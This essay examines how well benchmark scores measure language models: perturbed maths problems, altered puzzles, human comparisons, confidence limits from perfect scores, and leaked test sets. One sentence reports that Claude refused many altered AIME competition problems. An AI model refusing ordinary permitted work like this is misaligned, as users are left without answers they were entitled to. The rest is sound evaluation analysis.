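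The models would probably have scored higher on ordinary pairs. Writers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled a RoBERTa model, and the researchers discarded pairs in which neither statement fooled it. The human score also overstates how well a typical person would do, because it comes from majority votes among three of the ten best contributors. Newer models have done better on related tasks, such as Gu and Chen's logic questions.

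Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used test of school arithmetic. They filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers, producing 5,000 variants. In a second test, they also added a clause that seemed relevant but made no difference to the answer. These are the results for six of the 25 models:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
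|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names left most scores close to the originals. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more and made them vary more from one set of variants to another. But the evidence that new numbers cause errors is weak. The original score is based on 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and a fall of four or five points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their drops are not statistically significant under the test that Ivanova and colleagues (2025) consider appropriate. The scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini hardly fell.

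The drops in score caused by the irrelevant clause are far too large to be chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

This mistake could be reasonable if the reader assumes, following Grice's rule, that a speaker mentions only what matters. In another problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might hesitate over that too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give these problems to people. They showed the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, none with an irrelevant clause. Several models did no better, although some of the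 weaker ones improved considerably. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, scored highest on these problems.

### Rewording, renaming and typing errors

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' scores dropped significantly when researchers paraphrased the questions in standard tests, though the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found fairly stable rankings. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order does not change, was between 0.80 and 0.89 for four kinds of rewording and 0.82 for typing errors. The wording of a test therefore matters less for comparing models than for measuring how good each one is.

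Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the marking. They tested seven models on six tests, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. Testers often mark multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, without reading a reply. With this method, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the instructions.

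The variation almost vanished when another language model read Gemma-2's replies and compared them with the right answers. The average score was about 90%, and the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The reported range of 17 points for these scores must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. People who marked a sample of the replies largely agreed with the second model's marking.

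A model's average score can stay almost the same even when it gets some questions right only with one wording and others only with another. According to the human marks, only 73% of the 300 sampled questions were answered either correctly under all 12 versions of the instructions or incorrectly under all 12, so the set score over the 12 versions can't be higher than 73%. The share of consistent questions was 86% for the school science questions and 52% for a set of graduate-level science questions.

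Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Their results show that poor marking can create a large gap, but they don't show that models cope well with reworded questions. Marking is also unlikely to explain errors in mathematics. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Hua and colleagues got similar results when they marked answers with a language model and with an ordinary program that recognises equivalent expressions.

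Some newer models still do worse after changes that leave the right answer the same. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) examines whether models can work out what a piece of code does. GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on the original programs but 75.8% when the researchers renamed the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, fell only from 97.2% to 93.9%, and the drops were generally small for the other models. The paper calls GPT-5.2's result surprising, and researchers would need to repeat it before drawing conclusions about large models in general.

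Typing errors had a similar effect on GPT-5.4. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), its accuracy without typing errors was about 91%, whether or not it reasoned at length first. With reasoning, typing errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading models in the study. By contrast, Lehmann and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen3 models less dependent on shortcuts. The leading models lost the least accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions and the most on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, perhaps because a reader can often guess what a misspelled yes/no question means, while an arithmetic problem depends on more of its details.

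### Altered mathematics problems

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant has a different answer, but the same method still works. The hard variant looks almost as similar to the original, but the original method no longer works. The researchers tested 18 models, including these seven:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
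|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The top three models, all trained to reason at length, did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals. Most of the others did slightly worse, and memorisation seems to be the main reason. MATH is divided into training problems, which developers may use to train their models, and test problems, which they should not. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants. Its score dropped because it had done unusually well on problems it had probably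 seen, and the variants gave a better estimate of its ability. Llama 3.1 8B has the same pattern to a lesser degree.

Every model did much worse on the hard variants, but this is weak evidence of brittleness because Huang and colleagues deliberately made these problems harder. They asked for variants that need "deeper math understanding and harder problem-solving skills". A student who could solve the original would often fail the hard variant too, though the researchers did not test any students.

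In one original problem, ten people sit round a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. The probability is then 1/36, because only two of the six possible orders have the middle person presenting second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the variant correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

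Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on the hard variants and attributed 40% of them to memorisation, such as using the original method without checking that it still applied. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even so, the sample suggests that memorisation and the greater difficulty of the problems each account for a substantial part of the drop. Showing a model the original problem with its solution sometimes made it do worse on the hard variant.

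Later tests have used more kinds of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic changes to the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tests eight models. The leading commercial models still performed well under most of the changes, but Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer lowers the score even though the model has made no mathematical mistake. Some models that anyone can download did far worse. Their scores fell by up to 54% on average and collapsed completely under some kinds of change.

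These results are hard to compare, even when the tests use the same original problems. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that many such tests combine several types of change in one score, so the score doesn't show which type caused the drop. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a study that found a drop of up to 51.55% when it made progressively larger changes to the numbers in the problems. It also cites work that used new problems and attributed part of such drops to memorisation.

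### Puzzles that look familiar

Variants that are easier than the original avoid the main weakness of the hard mathematics problems, because difficulty can't explain why a model solves a hard puzzle and then fails a trivial version of it.

In a famous puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person changes the state of every locker, the second changes every second one, the third every third one, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version in which every second locker obviously ends up closed, but Gemini still answered ten.

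This is a clear failure, but the collection can't show how common such failures are. Its writers were told to test each altered puzzle on large models and to try another change if the models got it right. If a model fails one altered puzzle in ten, discarding the other nine leaves a collection that the model always fails.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has a more systematic set of 149 variants, based on 25 classic puzzles. The best models of the 11 tested solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, mainly because they gave the well-known solution to the original or overcomplicated the problem. Prompts that encouraged careful reasoning helped but did not close the gap. When a model gives the original puzzle's solution, memorisation is a more plausible cause than a lack of reasoning ability.

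Reasoning at length can make this mistake more likely. In another classic puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model that answered without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and applied the Fibonacci sequence.

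Some altered puzzles are ambiguous, however. Several changes in the rabbit test allowed more than one plausible answer, so instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution" were added. A reader who recognises a famous puzzle might also suspect that an odd detail is a typing error. Giving people the same puzzles is the best way to find out whether that is a reasonable excuse for a wrong answer.

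### Do people miss the changes too?

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares people and language models on altered riddles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. People did better than the models on riddles like this, which look as if they need a clever answer but have a straightforward one. So at least some failures on altered puzzles are due to the models rather than the puzzles, and models still had this problem in mid-2026.

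Gardner and colleagues took four of their ten tests themselves, using at least 100 original questions and a variant of each. No one answered questions they had written.

| Test | People: original | People: variants | Model: original | Model: variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| Perspectrum (does an argument support a claim?) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
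| Quoref (whom or what does a phrase refer to?) | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

Both people and models scored lower on all four tests, but the models' scores fell more. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so a good part of the model's drop may have come from harder or less clear questions. On IMDb, people lost only 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6, which is much stronger evidence that the model is brittle. The people were specialists who knew what kind of edits to expect, and ordinary readers might have lost more. BoolQ was not one of the four tests, so it is unclear how much of RoBERTa's 15-point drop there came from harder questions.

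People also miss some substitutions that seem obvious once pointed out. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this *Moses illusion* in 1981. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives another example, a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat. Many people name the strip without noticing that Snoopy is a dog. They are more likely to notice the mistake if the question calls him a mouse, because a mouse is less like a dog than a cat is.

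These human errors resemble the models' errors on altered puzzles, since both involve recognising something familiar and overlooking the detail that has changed. A model that misses such a detail isn't necessarily brittle in the sense used here, because the variant may be hard for people too. But the Moses illusion depends on the replacement being close in meaning to the original, so it gives no reason to expect that someone who knows the sun is bigger than a foot would get the egg yolk question wrong.

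### Right definitions, wrong examples

People's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and exams rely on this. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to discover the misunderstanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do.

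To make this precise, they define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and let F be the set of all interpretations that people hold, including mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of examples S with this property:

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

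A person who gets the whole keystone right must have understood the concept. If a language model gets the keystone right but its interpretation differs from f* somewhere else, Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

A correct answer to the question about the sun and the foot is good evidence that a person can answer similar questions, but not that the matcher described earlier can, because it follows a rule no person would use.

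Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, they tested whether it could recognise examples, write new ones, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

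| Model | Recognising examples: wrong | Writing examples: wrong | Editing examples: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

The paper gives higher figures than the table for recognising examples, averaging 0.55, because it doubles the error rate on that task so that guessing scores 1. The table shows the error rates before doubling, when guessing would score 50%.

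A definition is probably not a keystone for all of these tasks. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would still make mistakes writing one in regular metre. In psychology, the models had to decide whether posts from an online forum showed particular biases, and people who can define a bias may disagree about such cases. Mancoridis and colleagues concluded from examples of the models' errors that a person who understood the concept would not make them, but they did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Requiring the models to recognise several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, led to only modest improvements on further examples, which partly answers the objection that one definition is too little evidence of understanding.

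Another of the paper's experiments required no comparison with humans. A model wrote text that was meant either to be an example of a concept or not to be one, then judged that text in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted the intended answer in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in about 30%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did this in only about 2% of cases, so this kind of inconsistency was already rare in some models by early 2025.

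The reasoning models did less well in a third experiment, which started from questions in a general-knowledge test. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote related questions, answered each either correctly or with a small deliberate mistake, and marked its answers. The marks did not match the intended result in about 31% of cases overall and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this result as a lower bound on how often the models misunderstand a concept, because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But a poorly worded question or a simple slip would also count as a misunderstanding, so the true rate could be lower.

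## What does a high score on a fixed list show?

A program that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin gets each one right half the time. On average, it gets 20 out of 20 once in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) attempts, so a perfect score on even a short list practically rules out guessing. McKinstry built this comparison with guessing into his test.

A high score on a fixed list rules out guessing, but nothing else. The answer table and the sun rule described earlier both got their whole list right without guessing, although neither has any information about size. McKinstry reportedly claimed that only a truly conscious system could answer 100 questions without a mistake, even once. The chance of doing so by guessing is about 1 in 10³⁰, but a lookup table with the right entries would do it every time.

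The calculation also assumes that the tester did not pick the system because of its score. McKinstry's plan to breed programs by keeping the best scorers would break this assumption. If 1,048,576 programs all answered 20 questions at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got them all right. A second test with 20 new questions would show that this program had been lucky, because it would probably get only about ten right.

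### How many right answers rule out guessing?

According to the same statement, a system that gets 54 out of 100 is no better than random, while one that gets 55 is "minimally" conscious. The reason given is that researchers usually set the significance level at 5%, so a score must differ from chance by 5%. This confuses the distance between the threshold and 50 with the significance level, which is the probability that a guessing system would reach the threshold.

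The probability of getting at least k out of 100 by guessing is

P(k or more) = [C(100, k) + C(100, k+1) + ... + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right.

| Score out of 100 | Chance of scoring at least this much by guessing |
|---|---|
| 55 | 18.4% |
| 58 | 6.7% |
| 59 | 4.4% |
| 61 | 1.8% |

With a threshold of 55, nearly one in five systems that guess would count as minimally conscious. Keeping that share to at most 5% requires a threshold of 59. *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* also counts scores far below chance as intelligent, so the 5% has to cover both ends of the scale, and a system then needs to score at least 61 or at most 39.

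A longer list lowers the percentage a system needs to pass. On 300 questions, 55% is just enough to pass a one-sided 5% significance test. On the million items McKinstry hoped to collect, a system that got 50.1% right would differ significantly from a random one and would therefore count as intelligent, although it would get almost half of them wrong.

McKinstry's other criterion is that a system has average human intelligence if its score does not differ significantly from an average person's. This criterion becomes harder to meet as the list grows. Suppose an average person gets 95% right. On 20 questions, a system with 17 right answers (85%) would not differ significantly from that person, because someone who is right 95% of the time scores 17 or less in about one test in 13. On 1,000 questions, a system that got 85% right would score significantly lower than the person.

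### What a perfect score does allow

A perfect score supports a much more useful conclusion if the tester draws the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the questions in a certain file. Let e be the share of questions in that population that the system would get wrong. The chance that it gets N randomly drawn questions right is

(1 − e)ᴺ

The larger e is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. To find the 95% upper limit on the error rate, the tester looks for the value of e at which this chance is only 5%:

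(1 − e)ᴺ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 20, the limit is 13.9%. For N = 100, it is just under 3%. There is also a short approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small, so Ne ≈ 3 and

e ≈ 3/N

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact formula for the upper limit on a side effect's rate when no patient in a small trial suffers it. In one example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the upper limit is 28% at 90% confidence. This is below 31%, so the treatment looks better than nothing. At 95% confidence the limit would be 35%, and seven patients would be too few to support that conclusion. *Systematic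 reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/N approximation for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no side effects does not prove that a treatment has none.

A tester who wants to show that a system's error rate is below 1% needs 299 right answers in a row, because a system with an error rate of 1% or more would get that perfect score less than 5% of the time. Even with a rate just below 1%, the system would get nearly 10,000 answers wrong on the 999,000 questions that compare two of 1,000 objects. The error rate is also an average over all the questions, so a system could have a rate of 1% and be wrong about the egg yolk every time.

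A system's errors may be concentrated in a kind of question that random sampling seldom picks. Suppose that 5% of the questions in a population compare objects of similar size, and that a system gets half of those wrong and the rest of the population right. Its overall error rate is 2.5%, so it has about a 60% chance of answering 20 randomly drawn questions correctly. To find this weakness, a tester would have to sample separately from the close comparisons.

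### The limit holds only for the population sampled

A rule can be perfect for one kind of object and nearly useless for another. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question of the form "Is the sun bigger than X?" is right about every household object. It would score 100 out of 100 on a list of them, and the tester could correctly conclude that its error rate for household objects is below 3%.

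It is almost always wrong for the stars that people can see. According to *Chapter 18 The Stars*, from an astronomy textbook, about 6,000 stars are visible without a telescope, and only about 50 of them give off less light than the sun. A star that gives off more light isn't necessarily wider, since it may just be hotter. But EarthSky's *Top 10 cool things about stars that you probably didn’t know* (2026) reports that all but a handful of the visible stars are also bigger than the sun.

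The program is usually right about stars in the galaxy as a whole. Most are red dwarfs, which are small, cool and faint. *The Solar Neighborhood LVI* (LeBlanc, Johns and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 3,352 systems within about 82 light-years of the sun whose main star is a red dwarf. It puts red dwarfs at 75% of stars in the solar neighbourhood, and presumably in the rest of the Milky Way. The textbook counts 129 stars within 21 light-years, including 94 red dwarfs, 17 somewhat larger orange stars and 8 white dwarfs, the small remains of dead stars. These 119 stars are all smaller than the sun.

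| What X is in "Is the sun bigger than X?" | How often "yes" is right |
|---|---|
| Household objects | Always |
| Stars visible to the naked eye | About 1% of the time |
| Stars within 21 light-years | At least 92% of the time |

The textbook calls the difference between the last two groups a *selection effect*. A very bright star is visible to the naked eye from thousands of light-years away, while a star with a hundredth of the sun's brightness must be within five light-years to be seen. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, is too faint to see. According to the Vatican Observatory, no star visible to the naked eye is a red dwarf.

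Even "the stars near the sun" must be defined before anyone can sample them. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2021) puts the share of red dwarfs at about 61%, not 75%, largely because it also counts brown dwarfs, objects too light to shine steadily as stars do. Including brown dwarfs makes little difference to the program, since they are also smaller than the sun, but it could easily matter for another question.

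### People do not write questions at random

Volunteers who write a question about a star will probably choose one they can name, such as Sirius or Betelgeuse. Most famous stars are visible to the naked eye, and nearly all of those are bigger than the sun. So a program that always answers "yes" would do badly on volunteers' questions about stars, even though most stars are smaller than the sun. It would get all their questions about household objects right. Neither score estimates how often the program would be right about all the things that anyone could compare with the sun.

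A tester can still draw a random sample from the questions people have written. If a system correctly answers 299 questions drawn at random from the surviving mindpixel file, its error rate for the file is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 800 wrong answers among the file's 80,000 questions. The result applies only to what internet volunteers thought of asking between 2000 and 2005, so it doesn't cover questions about livers or egg yolks if nobody wrote any.

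The same problem remains when experts write the questions. For *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), experts in mathematics, software, law, medicine and finance wrote 820 problems, each of which took about 11 hours of work, including review. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the US postal service introduced only in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery or a mistake and the meeting may never have taken place. This question is much more careful than most mindpixels, but the experts did not draw it from any population, so 3/N gives no limit on how often a system would miss other anachronisms.

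### What happens when the list is public?

The limit also fails if the system has seen the answers. A system that gets 10% of new questions wrong has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of a perfect score on a list of 100 new questions. If it has memorised 80 of the 100 answers on a list, it only has to work out the other 20, and its chance rises to 12%.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that model developers widely used from 2024 onwards. Each task describes a fault in open-source software, and the model has to change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the set. OpenAI had prepared the set itself, paying experienced engineers to review each task.

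In the audit, OpenAI looked for signs that models had seen the tasks during training. It gave GPT-5 the description, the original programmers' solution and the tests for each task, then had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced the correction and the line numbers where it belonged from a task's identification number alone. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

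GPT-5 might have given the answers away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and then read the strongest examples. The audit is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

The answer key had faults too. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, deliberately choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, therefore have known flaws, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not examine. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the full set, because the examined tasks were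 selected for difficulty.

A right answer on tasks like these can be a reason for suspicion. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software, and it then included the setting in its solution.

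OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. It later reported that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This rise does not prove leakage, since the models also improved. OpenAI has since audited those tasks for flaws too.

Patel and colleagues kept all their problems private until they had tested the first models. They then published 615 and held back 205 of similar difficulty. If a later model does much better on the published problems than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. This comparison works only while the private problems stay private.

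The mindpixel file and its answers have been public for about 20 years, so a language model may well have been trained on them. The critics' variants are also public, in encyclopedia accounts that give the answer for the egg yolk. A model that answers the egg yolk question correctly could be repeating one of these accounts. To test whether it can compare sizes, someone should ask about an object that the accounts do not mention.

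### A hundred questions may count as ten

The formula for the limit counts each right answer as separate evidence, which is reasonable if the tester draws every question independently. This assumption fails if the tester draws ten questions and writes ten close variants of each, or if one volunteer contributes a run of questions about the sun and parts of the body. The matcher needs only the stored answer about the foot to answer questions about my hand, liver, nose and elbow.

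In the extreme case, a system gets either all ten variants in a group right or all ten wrong. The 100 questions then provide no more evidence than ten, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%. In less extreme cases, statisticians often estimate the effective number of questions as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that are always right or wrong together. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions count as about 18, and the limit is roughly 15%.

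Large tests of language models contain a lot of this overlap, even when no two questions look alike. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) studied the results of 395 models on every question in MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They used three-quarters of the models to choose 100 questions and the rest to check how well those questions predicted the full score. The average error was about 2 percentage points. A random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by nearly 4 points for a model that gets 65% right.

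One of their methods looks for *anchor points*. An ideal anchor point is a question that models get right exactly when they get a large group of other questions right. The method groups questions that the same models answered correctly, picks the most typical question in each group and weights it by the group's size, so the question chosen from a group containing 3% of all the questions counts for 3% of the estimated score.

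Their preferred method uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT. It treats the chance of a right answer as the result of a person's ability and a question's properties. In its basic form, the chance that a system with ability θ answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

Here e is about 2.718, β reflects how hard the question is, and α determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. For a question with α = 1 and β = 2, a system with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance, one with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 4 has an 88% chance. Maia Polo and colleagues allowed for up to 15 abilities. They estimated α and β from the earlier models' answers and grouped questions with similar values. They then used a new model's 100 answers to estimate its abilities and predict its results on the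 remaining questions.

The two methods differed most on 40 models specialised for fields such as biology, finance or programming. Anchor points based only on past right and wrong answers became much less reliable because these models had unusual strengths, while the errors of item response theory grew only slightly.

Researchers still use this approach. Patel and colleagues applied a two-parameter version to 53 combinations of model and settings, partly because some runs returned no answer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer in 2.3% of cases, which lowered its plain average below that of the next setting down. When they treated those cases as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting scored higher.

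### Ranking models is a different aim from covering questions

Patel and colleagues say the 100 questions reproduce the rankings from all 14,000. This is fair for models whose scores are far apart, but with an average error of 2 points, two models whose true scores differ by only one point could easily end up in the wrong order.

Even a perfect ranking would not show which questions a model gets wrong. Two models that score 90% on MMLU each get about 1,400 questions wrong, and they could have none of those questions in common. They would then rank equally but differ on a fifth of the test. The 100 selected questions also represent only the other questions on the same list, not subjects that the list leaves out.

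The two aims call for different questions. If every model answers "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" correctly, the question is useless for ranking them. But someone who wants to know whether a system ever fails on simple comparisons would keep it and add more like it.

The method works because models have tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, and a brittle model departs from that pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that "fail on simple questions while answering complicated ones correctly", and they recommend choosing new questions regularly as models change. If all earlier models had answered both the foot and egg yolk questions correctly, the method would group the two questions and could keep only the one about the foot. A new model that got the foot question right and the egg yolk question wrong would then get full credit for both.

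## Could a longer list ever cover every possible question?

The pattern "Is X bigger than Y?" could by itself fill McKinstry's surviving file of about 80,000 questions. With 283 objects, there are 283 choices for X and 282 for Y, which makes 79,806 questions. Volunteers also wrote questions about Napoleon, murder and brushing teeth, so the file cannot contain every comparison among even those 283 objects. The 1.4 million mindpixels that the project counted in 2004 would not have covered every comparison among 1,184 objects.

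"Bigger" is also just one adjective. With ten adjectives, such as "heavier", "older" and "hotter", the 283 objects give 798,060 questions. Adding one of 100 conditions, such as "when frozen", to each question brings the total to nearly 80 million. Some of these questions would be silly, but people could still answer most of them.

Longer sentences increase the total much faster. "Is the sun bigger than my foot and an egg yolk bigger than a pea?" joins two comparisons. Any of the 79,806 can come first and any can come second, which makes about 6.4 billion questions. Joining three makes about 5 × 10¹⁴, which would take 16 million years to read at one per second.

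However, these joined questions add little to what a system must learn. If it has the 79,806 basic answers and handles "and" correctly, it can work out the rest. Similarly, an eight-digit pocket calculator can add 10¹⁶ different pairs of numbers without storing the sums. The huge totals therefore count against a table with one entry per question, but not against every finite system.

### Infinite, or just too many?

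If questions can be any length, there are infinitely many of them. "Is 2 bigger than 1?" can be followed by "Is 3 bigger than 2?" and so on forever. Limiting their length makes the number finite, but it can still be far too large for anyone to write a complete list.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimates how many messages someone could type in 500 characters. With 95 characters to choose from, including the space, there are 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so he limits the messages to at most 85 words, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones. That leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages, an estimate he calls extremely crude. For comparison, he calculates that the observable universe would hold only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) wide.

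Most strings of common words are still nonsense, so there must be far fewer real questions than that. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, but says he chose this figure arbitrarily. The choice matters a great deal, because eight billion people each writing one sentence per second could write 10¹⁵ sentences in about 35 hours, but would need about four trillion years to write 10³⁰.

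Counting the joined comparisons avoids this guesswork. A question that joins ten of them fits easily into 500 characters, and there are about 10⁴⁹ such questions, all meaningful. So even with a modest limit on length, there are far more questions than people could ever list.

### Systems that agree on the whole list

A list that omits even one question cannot show that a system is right about everything. Imagine a system that answers every question correctly, and a copy that gives the opposite answer to one question not on the list. Both get a perfect score, so the tester cannot use the list to tell them apart. Adding the missing question exposes this copy, but another copy could differ on a question the list still omits.

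If n yes-or-no questions are missing from the list, there are 2ⁿ ways to answer them. The four small programs described earlier all answered the same four questions correctly. A system that does so could answer the six variants in 2⁶ = 64 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Half of the 64 include a "yes" for the egg yolk and half a "no". If the tester had no reason to think any of the 64 more likely than the others, a perfect score on the four questions would give no information about how the system would answer the egg yolk question.

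Testers usually do have such reasons. They expect a system that compares everything else correctly to get the sun and an egg yolk right too. That expectation may be sensible, but it comes from beliefs about how systems work, not from the list.

### A table with no gaps

The answer table described earlier fails because most questions are missing from it. Philosophers have also discussed an imaginary table with nothing missing. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input. Stuart Shieber reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that they thought such a machine would meet Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary idea of it. They concluded that a definition must also involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted by McDermott).

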